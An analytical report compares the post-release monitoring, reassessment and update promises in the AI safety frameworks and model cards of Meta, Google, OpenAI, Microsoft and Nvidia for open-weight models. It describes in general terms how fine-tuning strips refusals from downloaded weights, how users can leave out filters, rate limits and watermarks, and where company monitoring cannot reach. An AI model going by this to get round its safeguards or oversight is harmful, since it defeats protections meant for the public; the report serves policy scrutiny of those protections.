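# What open-weight AI developers promise to do after release: monitoring, reassessment and response clauses at Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia

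## What releasing the weights changes, and which documents make the promises

An AI model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or alter it on their own computers. Open-weight model families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi and Nvidia's Nemotron. All five companies also publish documents on how they find and limit severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks.

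Some passages in those documents cover what the company will monitor after release, when it will reassess the risk, and what it will do about harm. Much of this language fits a hosted service better than an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on the company's own servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. Any such promise therefore raises the separate questions of how firm it is and whether the company can still keep it once copies of the model are on other people's machines.

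### What the company loses when copies are out

Suppose a user finds a wording that gets a hosted model to explain something it should refuse to explain. The request and the answer pass through the company's servers, so the company can log them, run a classifier over them, limit the user's requests or close the account. It can add a filter the same afternoon. It can also retrain the model and replace it for everyone at once, or take it offline. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which serves as Nvidia's safety framework, lists several such measures: caps on requests, identity checks on heavy users, classifiers that block misuse, and a return to an earlier version of the model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists much the same measures, plus logging and abuse monitoring.

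If the same user runs a downloaded copy instead, the request never leaves their machine. The company doesn't learn of it and has no account to close. A corrected version of the model reaches only the people who choose to download it, and the old file still works. Deleting the company's download page stops new downloads from that page, but everyone who already has the file can keep it and pass it on. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on chosen examples, until it no longer refuses.

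OpenAI states the difference most plainly in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. It warns that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or to optimise directly for harm, and that OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. Simkin and colleagues concede the point in milder terms, writing that there are "fewer opportunities" to reduce risk when a model is available for download. They add that the remaining risk isn't always higher than with a complete system. That seems right, at least for a weak model, which can be less dangerous in the open than a strong one behind an interface.

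Some safeguards come with the weights, but others depend on whoever runs the model, including some of the people they are meant to stop. Refusal training is part of the weights, though fine-tuning can remove it. Nvidia also gives away NeMo Guardrails, software that checks a language model's inputs and outputs, and can update it as new threats appear. But the software protects nobody unless the person running the model installs it. OpenAI likewise says that in some settings, developers using gpt-oss will have to build extra safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's own hosted products.

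How much this matters depends on the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is newer than the gpt-oss card, argues that many risks from harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to run influence operations, are better handled by measures around the model, such as monitoring after deployment, than by tests before it. That is reasonable for a hosted service. With an open-weight model, however, those measures are mostly unavailable, and OpenAI has already described the tests as a poor fit for these risks.

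After release, the company can't act on the copies other people hold, but it can still retest its own copy, read outside research, take reports from the public, issue warnings and change what it releases next. If it also hosts the model, as Nvidia does with some of its models on a trial site for developers, it sees the traffic on that site. Outside researchers can also examine the model's internals, which a hosted service doesn't allow. Meta counts this scrutiny among the main benefits of releasing weights.

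Because OpenAI and Meta can't fix a model's weights after releasing them, they rely more on testing before release. OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires strong safeguards before deployment. OpenAI also found that on most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the performance of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b without special training. Meta promises that whenever it considers releasing a model's weights, it will similarly give the model extra training in the risky domains to estimate the upper limit of what it can do.

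A worst-case fine-tuning test of this kind is probably the strongest protection an open release has, but it measures only what an attacker could do with the methods of that month. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, because the techniques for drawing them out keep improving. By that reasoning, the pre-release estimate for a model that nobody can recall can only turn out too low. The danger the model adds can still shrink if other freely available models overtake it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for this by weighing a model's uplift against tools already available, including open-weight models. In either case the judgement made on release day goes out of date, which is why the clauses about the time after release matter.

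### The documents and their versions

The frameworks grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish how they would evaluate and reduce severe risks. Though the first such policies dated from September 2023, before the summit, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including all five covered here, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

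Law has since become a second reason to write these frameworks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It keeps the older Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practice goes further than the law requires. Microsoft says it revised its framework in February 2026 in response to the same two sets of rules and New York's RAISE Act. Each framework also defines which models count as "frontier" and so fall under it, so a company can have both a framework and an open-weight model that the framework doesn't cover.

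Some documents sit below the frameworks and cover particular models. A company publishes a model card with a model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a "system card" because other people will build the models into their own systems and make their own safety decisions. Google publishes cards for its Gemma models, and has issued terms of use and a prohibited-use policy for the family. The terms and the policy mostly bind the user, not Google, so they contain few promises about what Google will do after release, but they are where Google states what it may do about misuse.

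Of the five companies, only Meta has clearly replaced its framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) announced the successor to the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) on 8 April 2026. The successor has a new name and, among other changes, new rules for models at the higher risk levels.

| Company | Document | Version and date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
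| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Version 1.1, 3 February 2025 | Meta replaced it on 7 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2.0, 7 April 2026 | Latest known version |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025, revised February 2026 | The revision is the latest known version |
| Nvidia (Simkin and colleagues) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | "Applicable from August 2025"; no version number | Latest known version |
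| OpenAI | gpt-oss model card | 5 August 2025 | Belongs to the two gpt-oss models |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, as METR listed it in December 2025 | Still in use beside the newer framework, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 2026; the text bears no date | Latest known version |
| Google | Gemma model cards, terms of use, prohibited-use policy | A card for each model; no common version number | Varies with the Gemma release |
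| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, as METR listed it in December 2025 | Any later revision unconfirmed |

The "latest known" version of a document may not be the one in force in December 2026. Companies replace these documents without much notice, and the version numbers for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework come from METR's December 2025 list. OpenAI says it will keep changing its framework, so version 2 may not be the latest. The evidence is a little stronger for Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft promises to discuss possible improvements at least every twelve months, and Meta promises an update at least every twelve months. Counted from their latest known versions, those periods end in February and April 2027, so neither company had a 2026 deadline that required it to replace them.

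### Five questions for each clause

In this report, a clause is a sentence or passage that states what the company will, may or can do. To compare documents with such different purposes, this report applies a single test of its own to every clause. None of the companies uses this test, and no law prescribes it.

1. Is there a trigger, meaning an event or date that obliges the company to act?
2. Is there a definite action?
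3. Is there a deadline?
4. Does the action produce something public?
5. Can the company still carry it out once the weights are out?

A clause is *specific* if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. It is *checkable* if an outsider could detect a breach from public evidence. A yes to the fourth question is most of what a clause needs to be checkable, but not all, as one of the examples below shows. The fifth question is independent of the others. For example, a company could promise to block abusive accounts within 24 hours and report the number every month. That promise would be specific and largely checkable, but it would do nothing about downloaded copies of a model.

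Whether a clause is a promise depends first on its verb. "Will" makes a promise, while "may" and "can" describe an option that the company is free not to take. When OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", it does not commit itself to any consultation. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" are harder to classify because they often follow a "will". The promise is then real, but the company decides whether it applies, and an outsider who disagrees has no fixed standard to cite. Phrases such as "we aim to" and "we plan to" fall between a promise and an option, because they state an intention that the company can drop without having said anything false.

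Small differences in wording can change what a document commits a company to. In the introduction to its 2026 framework, Meta says that it will "review it at least annually, and update it as appropriate", which promises a review but leaves updates to Meta's discretion. Near the end, Meta promises to update the framework when it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or Meta's adherence to it, has materially suffered, "or at least every twelve months, whichever is sooner". If no new version exists in May 2027, someone relying on the later passage could say that Meta had broken its promise, while Meta could cite the introduction and say that it had reviewed the framework and found nothing to change.

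### The test on two sentences

Microsoft ends the section on updates to its framework with the sentence "All material revisions will be made public within 30 days of adoption". The clause uses the verb "will" and has a trigger (adoption of a material revision), an action (publication), a deadline (30 days) and a public output (the revised text). It doesn't depend on where copies of a model are, so the answer to the fifth question is also yes. Few clauses about the time after release meet all five criteria.

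Outsiders can still only partly check this clause. The thirty days run from adoption, which happens inside Microsoft, and the change log at the back of the document gives only months ("February 2025" and "February 2026"). If Microsoft had adopted the current text at the start of January and published it at the end of February, the published document would look the same. Microsoft also decides what counts as "material". An outsider could catch a breach only through a leak, or if Microsoft's public conduct revealed a rule it hadn't yet published. Under the rest of the sentence, revisions "where appropriate, may be published at the same time" as Microsoft adopts them, which adds nothing on the reading above. The clause also doesn't apply in a year with no revision. The promise that still applies then is to hold an "explicit discussion" at least every twelve months, which leaves no public record.

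Meta and OpenAI make the same kind of promise, and Microsoft's is not better in every respect. OpenAI also gives itself thirty days and adds a changelog with reasons for each material update, but its framework has no date from which to count the thirty days. Meta promises only a "timely" update with a justification and sets no deadline. However, its change log gives an exact date, 7 April 2026, and its announcement came out on 8 April, so readers can see that the delay was one day if the first date is the date of adoption.

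Simkin and colleagues write in the abstract of Nvidia's framework that it will be "regularly reviewed and updated" to reflect new findings, emerging threats and progress in the industry. The word "will" makes this a promise too. But new findings and emerging threats turn up every week, and although they are reasons for an update, none is an event after which Nvidia must act. "Regularly" sets no interval. The action is clear enough in outline, though changing one footnote would satisfy it. Nvidia sets no deadline and doesn't promise to publish the result of a review or keep a log of changes. On the fifth question, its sentence does as well as Microsoft's.

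The Nvidia sentence therefore gets a yes on the second and fifth questions, and it is neither specific nor checkable. These answers don't show how diligent Nvidia is. The company may review the framework every month, but an outsider couldn't tell from the sentence, which sets no date by which Nvidia must report a review.

Both sentences pass the fifth question because they concern a document, which the company still controls. Promises about paperwork will nearly always pass it, but they also do the least about a model already in circulation. Even if Microsoft publishes a revised framework exactly on the thirtieth day, every downloaded copy of a model will behave as it did before.

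## Which released models each framework covers

A company can release a model outside its definition of "frontier", ignore it afterwards and still keep every promise it made about frontier models. Some definitions depend on how capable a model is, some on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it), and some on whether a law covers the model.

### The entry rules

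Meta uses "Frontier AI" for a new or substantially modified general-purpose model that is highly capable, that "we are developing for deployment", and that meets either a capability criterion or a compute criterion. Releasing weights counts as deployment, so open models are not exempt. A model meets the capability criterion if it is "reasonably likely" to be more capable than "our existing models or the most advanced models" in one of three risk areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. It also meets this criterion if it is likely to match or beat a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe if it had no safeguards. The compute criterion is at least 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

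The definition that Meta dropped in April 2026 covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence, so a company that trailed its competitors would never have a covered model. The new wording refers to "our existing models or the most advanced models". The natural reading is that a model can now qualify by exceeding only Meta's own earlier ones, though Meta could argue that it has to exceed both. Under either reading, Meta judges what is "reasonably likely", and outsiders cannot see how it reached that judgement.

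Microsoft runs an initial check, the "leading indicator assessment", on any model that falls under the frontier requirements of applicable laws. It names the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. The check uses hard benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well enough then goes through deeper tests for dangerous capabilities.

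The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. For a model offered in Europe, the EU's lower threshold will usually determine whether it is covered.

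Microsoft adopted this rule in its February 2026 revision. Anyone can look up the law, and Microsoft can't quietly narrow it. But legislators can, and the framework would then cover fewer models even if Microsoft left its text unchanged. Microsoft also runs the check when it fine-tunes its own or another company's model using more than a third of the base model's compute. If it doesn't know that compute figure for another company's model, it uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as the threshold. Its other models fall under a broader AI governance programme that covers everything it develops. Microsoft says it optimises many of its models for speed and efficiency, not advanced capabilities. That seems to describe the small Phi models, though the framework never mentions them.

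OpenAI has two frameworks with different rules for which models they cover. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as California defines them and models with systemic risk under the EU act. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI checked gpt-oss-120b against all three categories that the Preparedness Framework tracks (biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and AI self-improvement), so it has applied to an open model. Whether the newer framework also covers gpt-oss-120b depends on the model's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published but outsiders can estimate.

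It is harder to tell which models Nvidia's framework covers. Simkin and colleagues state that Nvidia has no frontier models under development. Like the definition Meta dropped, theirs requires a frontier model to exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced models currently in existence". Taken literally, this definition covers a model only if it is more capable than every existing model, and only until someone releases a better one.

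Nvidia sorts its AI models into five risk classes, MR1 to MR5, by intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A model's class is its highest score on any of the three. On capabilities, machine translation is MR1, text generation MR2, molecule discovery MR3, a wide variety of distinct capabilities MR4, and a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" MR5. An autonomous agent that acts without its user's approval is always MR5.

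The class determines who must approve the model. An independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, should approve a detailed risk assessment for MR5. A business unit leader approves MR4. For MR3, engineering teams document their safeguards and test results and review them periodically. For MR1 and MR2, they only document the results. Simkin and colleagues concede that such a simple sorting method has reliability problems, but consider these factors a better proxy for risk than compute thresholds.

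Nvidia's framework could put a general-purpose language model such as Nemotron in either MR4 or MR5. Generating text would alone make it MR2, but people use it for whatever they like, which seems to fit the "undefined capabilities" of MR5. Simkin and colleagues treat MR5 as the frontier class, at one point writing "MR5 (frontier models)". If Nemotron is MR5, Nvidia has a frontier model according to the framework's risk table but none according to its abstract. If it is MR4 because Nvidia can list its capabilities, no independent committee has to approve it.

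Nvidia can also lower a model's class by limiting its use, though not by adding safeguards. If Nvidia tests a model under well-defined conditions and then technically restricts it to those conditions, an MR5 model can become MR4. This makes sense for a hosted service or a warehouse robot. But anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the restriction, so Nvidia shouldn't lower an open model's class on these grounds. Simkin and colleagues don't exclude downloadable models when they describe the rule.

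It is unconfirmed whether Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers Gemma. Safety results in a Gemma model card wouldn't be enough to show that it does, because a company can test a model without taking on any further obligations for it. The card would at least have to name the framework and report results against its thresholds, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Without that, readers shouldn't assume the framework's promises apply to Gemma.

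### The training compute of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI did publish its chip-hours, reporting that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Converting those hours into operations requires assuming the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak that a real training run achieves. Nvidia's stated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, is a reasonable value for the speed, and 40% is a fair guess for the share in a large run.

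2,100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations

That estimate is about 30% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 3% of the 10^26 threshold in Meta's framework and California's act. Assuming 30% or 50% utilisation instead gives 2.2 or 3.7 × 10^24. The chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a run that used it throughout could have done more. Even then, reaching 10^25 would have required the chips to sustain two-thirds of their 8-bit peak for the whole run, which is unlikely. The run could not have reached 10^26, because every chip would have had to work at nearly seven times its 8-bit peak.

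The bigger uncertainty is which training the hours include. OpenAI gives the figure in its account of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, one of its hosted models, but gives no hours for that phase. Meta's criterion and California's act both count such training. The reinforcement learning would have had to use more than twice the compute of pretraining to bring the total to 10^25, which is possible but seems improbable for this model.

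A cruder method needs no hardware figures. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token. At that rate, 3 × 10^24 operations would mean nearly 100 trillion tokens, while OpenAI mentions only "trillions". The chips probably ran well below 40% of their peak, and the true pretraining figure is probably lower than 3 × 10^24. gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer chip-hours, which puts it at around 3 × 10^23 operations by the chip-hour method.

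On compute alone, neither gpt-oss model falls under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its clauses about reports and updates would apply to them only if the European Commission designated the models or OpenAI chose to apply the framework anyway.

### Where the other open models fall

Few companies publish chip-hours, but if a model's active parameter count is known, the rule of six operations gives the number of training tokens that would take the model over a threshold.

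| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | about 325 trillion | about 3,250 trillion |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | about 120 trillion | about 1,200 trillion |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | about 56 trillion | about 560 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion, if all are active | about 54 trillion | about 540 trillion |
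| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | about 40 trillion | about 400 trillion |

Large models are now commonly trained on tens of trillions of tokens, while several hundred trillion would be extraordinary. So Phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024, is almost certainly below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Unless the Commission designates it, only Microsoft's broader governance programme covers it, not the framework. Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 31B are probably below the threshold too. Muse Spark Open could well be above it, especially once reinforcement learning is counted.

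For Meta's two models, the capability criterion matters more than compute. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, and The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a small model for running agents on a single consumer graphics card. Meta trained it mostly on the outputs of the much larger Muse Spark, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. This technique, distillation, passes on some of what the larger model learned. Meta's definition of Frontier AI doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model, so Glimmer's total presumably includes only its own training. Because Glimmer is a small model trained to imitate a larger one, it is also unlikely to beat Meta's existing models in any risk area, or to match one that Meta has judged dangerous without safeguards. Glimmer therefore probably doesn't meet the definition.

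Meta said it had evaluated Glimmer against its safety framework's standards for assessing open-weight models before release, The Indian Express reported, though the definition of Frontier AI doesn't seem to require this. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers the same three risk areas as the framework and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. After release, however, Meta promises preparedness reports and updates to them for Frontier AI. If evidence against Glimmer emerged next year and Meta did nothing, it could answer that the promise never covered this model. Testing Glimmer under the framework could be read as accepting the framework's duties, but the definition doesn't support that inference.

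The case for coverage is stronger for the larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced its release on 15 October and gave its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already called Muse Spark 1.2 "our latest foundation model" in August, so by October it was one of Meta's existing models. It is therefore odd to ask whether it was likely to be more capable than those models.

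Comparing Muse Spark 1.2 with a dangerous predecessor works better here. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) concluded that Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, tested without safeguards, met the "high risk" threshold in both cybersecurity and the chemical and biological area. "High" means that deploying the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. Strictly, the definition requires Meta to have "determined" this, which is stronger than being unable to rule it out, but the report treats the finding as reaching the threshold. If version 1.2 is at least as advanced as 1.1, which is the obvious assumption, its open release is a Frontier AI release.

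It is less certain which document Meta applied. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported Meta as saying that the model had received extra safety training, because others can modify open weights, and had met the release criteria in a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta's April 2026 framework is called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta may have renamed or replaced it, or the newspaper may have got the name wrong. If a new version exists, its definition of Frontier AI may differ from the one above.

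### Altered copies

On the day of the Muse Spark Open release, PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning it and training it further with reinforcement learning. Other people will therefore produce altered versions, some with the refusals removed, which raises the question of whether the entry rules cover those versions.

Microsoft's rule on fine-tuning applies only when Microsoft does the fine-tuning, and its default threshold is high, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is slightly more than the estimate above for the whole pretraining of gpt-oss-120b. Under the default, the rule would not require a check on that model until Microsoft had used roughly as much compute to alter it as OpenAI used to pretrain it. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that much compute.

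Nvidia plans to prevent unrestricted fine-tuning of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its fine-tuning software. Simkin and colleagues say this would make it harder to train a model on dangerous tasks or weaken its refusals. The restriction would only hinder people who use Nvidia's software, and only when they fine-tune frontier models, which Nvidia says it isn't developing.

Section 3.3.1 of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the Meta clause that comes closest to covering versions of its models modified by others. Meta presumes that "non-material" modifications to a Frontier AI model, including light fine-tuning and added tools, have the same risk rating as the original, and they "remain subject to at least equivalent mitigations". Meta requires a new preparedness report only if a modification meets criteria such as a substantial increase in compute or capability. The clause doesn't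 specify who makes the modification, so read literally, it could apply to anyone's fine-tune of Muse Spark Open.

Section 3.3.1 almost certainly concerns Meta's own modifications, although read literally it also covers other people's. The framework describes frontier AI as a model that "we are developing", where "we" means Meta. Its criteria for a new report concern releases, mostly of what Meta calls "our existing released models". Most importantly, Meta can't keep a stranger's copy "subject to" any mitigation, so on the literal reading it would be making a promise it has no means of keeping. The clause also covers only modifications that increase capabilities in the risk areas, and a fine-tune that removes refusals makes existing abilities easier to use without adding new ones.

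The literal reading would also do little for the public, because it would let Meta presume that someone else's modified version is no riskier than the original and skip a new report. The presumption is least useful where the original rating is high. Meta assigns the rating before it adds safeguards, so a copy without refusals might well deserve the same rating. But Meta justified releasing Muse Spark 1.1 by the lower risk that remained after it had added several layers of safeguards. Anyone who fine-tunes the refusals out of an open model and runs it without filters removes the safeguards that such a judgement depends on.

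Before releasing an open-weight model, Meta tests its safeguards against attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Only the framework's monitoring and reassessment clauses cover modifications that those tests didn't anticipate.

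## What each company promises to watch after release

If someone trains the refusals out of an open-weight model and posts the result, its developer has to find out before it can reassess the risk or warn anyone. The developer's monitoring clauses describe how it expects to do so.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give an outside view of what monitoring can include in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which they wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. They drew on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They define monitoring broadly, as any kind of measurement made once a system is at least partly in use, which includes retesting a model and collecting incident reports. Workshop participants complained that they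 had no standards to monitor against. The publication isn't a standard either, so no company can breach it, but it helps to show what a company's clause leaves out.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds:

- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (does the service run consistently?)
- human factors (how do people interact with it?)
- security (is it open to attack or misuse?)
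- compliance (does it follow the rules that apply?)
- large-scale impacts (what does it do to people and society more widely?)

Operational monitoring doesn't apply to a downloaded model, because the company runs no service. Monitoring functionality takes on a different meaning, because an unaltered file doesn't drift but the methods for getting past its refusals improve. The five companies' clauses are mostly about security. Large-scale impacts get the least attention, and the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list under that heading is the difficulty of capturing the downstream effects of open-weight models.

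### Clauses that depend on the company's own servers

On cyberattacks, Meta promises that it will "monitor for malicious cyber usage and breaches in our mitigations across our products". This is a real promise, and it is fairly clear what Meta will look for, but "across our products" limits where it has to look. When Meta lists its products and services, it names Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp, and its ads and business products, and mentions its open models separately. Its glossary similarly uses "closed release" for models in Meta products and "open release" for weights given out. Someone who uses Muse Spark Open on a rented server to write malware isn't using a Meta product in that sense, so Meta could keep its promise without ever looking for that person.

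The narrow reading is more likely, because Meta can't see what people do with downloaded copies and so couldn't keep the promise if "product" meant anything it releases. For loss of control, Meta expects to analyse an even narrower set of usage, that of the models its own staff run internally.

Microsoft promises monitoring "as appropriate", including "abuse monitoring in line with Microsoft's Product Terms". The Product Terms are the contract terms for customers who license Microsoft's software and online services. They could apply to traffic from a Phi model that Microsoft runs for a customer on its Azure cloud, but if someone runs the same model on a laptop, Microsoft receives no traffic to monitor. Microsoft could also narrow its abuse monitoring by rewriting the Product Terms, and its promise to publish material revisions of the framework within 30 days wouldn't obviously cover that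 change.

OpenAI describes its practice in the present tense. To find out whether a model needs further safeguards, it relies on threat intelligence after deployment and on "classifiers, automated detection, human review, and investigations", among other techniques. Classifiers and automated detection need traffic to analyze, and OpenAI receives none when gpt-oss runs on someone else's machine. Threat intelligence is more promising because it can come from anywhere, but OpenAI doesn't commit to gathering any about its open models.

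Simkin and colleagues call access control and proactive monitoring "equally critical". Yet they introduce Nvidia's request caps, identity checks and misuse classifiers, all of which require an API, as "key strategies" for slowing down a hazard, and never write that Nvidia will apply them to a given model.

Their worked example shows how much depends on that. Simkin and colleagues score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying three quantities:

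risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A fault that is easy to detect adds 0.5 to the last bracket, while a latent one adds 2. In the example, an adversarial prompt makes a model produce disinformation, and the initial score is 49. The formula can't produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so the numbers are probably placeholders. Three controls then reduce the score to 5. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less frequent, rate limiting slows its onset, and a hidden watermark in the output makes it easier to detect.

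A person running downloaded weights can leave out the prompt filter and the rate limit, which belong to the system around the model, and the watermark, which the text-generation software adds. The score of 5 therefore applies to the hosted version, and a copy on someone's own machine would score much closer to 49. Simkin and colleagues write that the methods of mitigation need careful thought "based on the deployment strategy", but they don't work through the example for a download.

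A company can still learn something about its open models from hosted traffic. If Meta runs Muse Spark 1.2 in its apps, a prompt that jailbreaks the hosted version may well jailbreak Muse Spark Open too, though Meta says it gave the open model extra safety training, which could make the two behave differently. But the traffic is a poor sample of misuse, because people with something to hide have good reason to prefer an open copy that nobody logs.

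### Meta's promise on chemical and biological safeguards

One monitoring clause, as worded, could cover downloaded models. In its section on chemical and biological risks, Meta writes, "Following deployment, we will continue to monitor for the efficacy of our mitigations." The clause doesn't mention products, and Meta's glossary counts an open release as a form of deployment. If Muse Spark Open is Frontier AI, as seems likely, Meta has promised to keep checking whether its safeguards work. Muse Glimmer probably falls outside the promise, for the reasons given earlier.

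Meta says in the same glossary entry that "not all actions or requirements" in the framework apply to every type of deployment. It gives one example, requirements specific to its limited trials with a small percentage of product users, and doesn't say which requirements open releases are exempt from. If someone accused Meta of not monitoring an open model, it could therefore answer that the monitoring clause didn't apply.

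Meta can't monitor the safeguards in other people's copies of a model, but it can test them on its own copy. To illustrate what it requires before external deployment, its framework cites BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses to give information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the tester uses a typical set of attacks. Meta could rerun the test every few months with attacks that researchers have published since the release. If the rate under attack fell from 50% to 15%, Meta would have a clear sign that the safeguards were failing against newer attacks, without needing user logs.

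That test would still miss the main problem with open weights, which is that anyone who has a copy can train the refusals away. It measures only resistance to clever prompts. Meta's tests before release include this kind of training attack. To measure efficacy the same way after release, Meta would have to repeat the attack with new and cheaper methods and record how much effort an attacker still needs to remove the safeguards. The clause promises only monitoring and names no method, so Meta could do this or something much weaker.

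Meta writes that updating the framework requires it "to observe models in their deployed context", and it lists "more advanced methods for performing post-deployment monitoring" among its topics for future research. This candour is welcome, but it means Meta considered its monitoring methods unfinished when it adopted the promise.

### Signals that reach the company from outside

Everything else a company can learn about downloaded copies comes from other people or from its own tests. The table sorts the signals the five companies mention, plus one that none of them mentions.

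| Signal | Needs the company's servers? | Who mentions it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests and answers, read by classifiers or staff | Yes | Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia |
| Accounts and identity checks | Yes | Meta, Nvidia |
| Reports from users, customers or the public | No | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia |
| Press, regulators and incident databases | No | OpenAI, Nvidia; Meta and Microsoft in general terms |
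| Outside research and newly published attacks | No | Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia |
| Retests of the company's own copy with new attacks | No | Meta, by implication |
| Tests of altered versions that others publish | No | None |

Microsoft has the clearest clause on receiving reports. It provides "channels for employees, customers, and external parties to report concerns" about how a model performs and about possible vulnerabilities or incidents. Someone who finds a dangerous fine-tune of Phi can therefore report it without being a customer. Unusually, an outsider can partly check this clause by trying to send a report, though that alone wouldn't show whether anyone at Microsoft reads it. The paper by Simkin and colleagues is less explicit, but a footnote on handling AI incidents points to Nvidia's page for reporting security vulnerabilities.

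According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, people don't file reports when it is too much trouble or when they don't know that they can. Open models add a further problem, because the person running the copy may be the abuser, and the victim of a scam message usually doesn't know which model wrote it. Simkin and colleagues value watermarks because they could identify the model, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that adversarial users can easily remove them from text.

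OpenAI lists the widest range of sources, writing that an incident "may be detected" through automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators, the press, and "review of on- or off-platform activity". "Off-platform" is the most useful word for open models in any of these documents, because it could cover a forum where people swap jailbreaks or a site that hosts altered copies of gpt-oss. OpenAI doesn't explain the term, though, and it may only mean tracking a banned ChatGPT user on social media. The phrase "may be detected" also describes how OpenAI might learn of an incident, without obliging it to look for one.

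It is also unclear whether the Frontier Governance Framework covers gpt-oss at all. The framework summarises OpenAI's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which has "a broad scope" and may well cover an incident involving gpt-oss, but the published summary doesn't settle the point.

Simkin and colleagues describe how Nvidia built its list of possible hazards from market data, consultation and four public collections, including the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The list helps Nvidia's teams think of risks when they assess a product, which is different from monitoring a released model, and the paper includes no promise to update it. Simkin and colleagues consider the approach suitable for models with known uses and well-defined capabilities, and turn to stress tests for frontier models.

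Incident databases and the press are not fully independent sources. A participant in the NIST workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a company that follows both may be getting the same stories twice. Rao and colleagues also cite a finding that each database applies its own criteria. The harms that the frameworks were written for are the least likely to appear early in either source, because people using a model to plan something like a biological attack would try to keep it secret.

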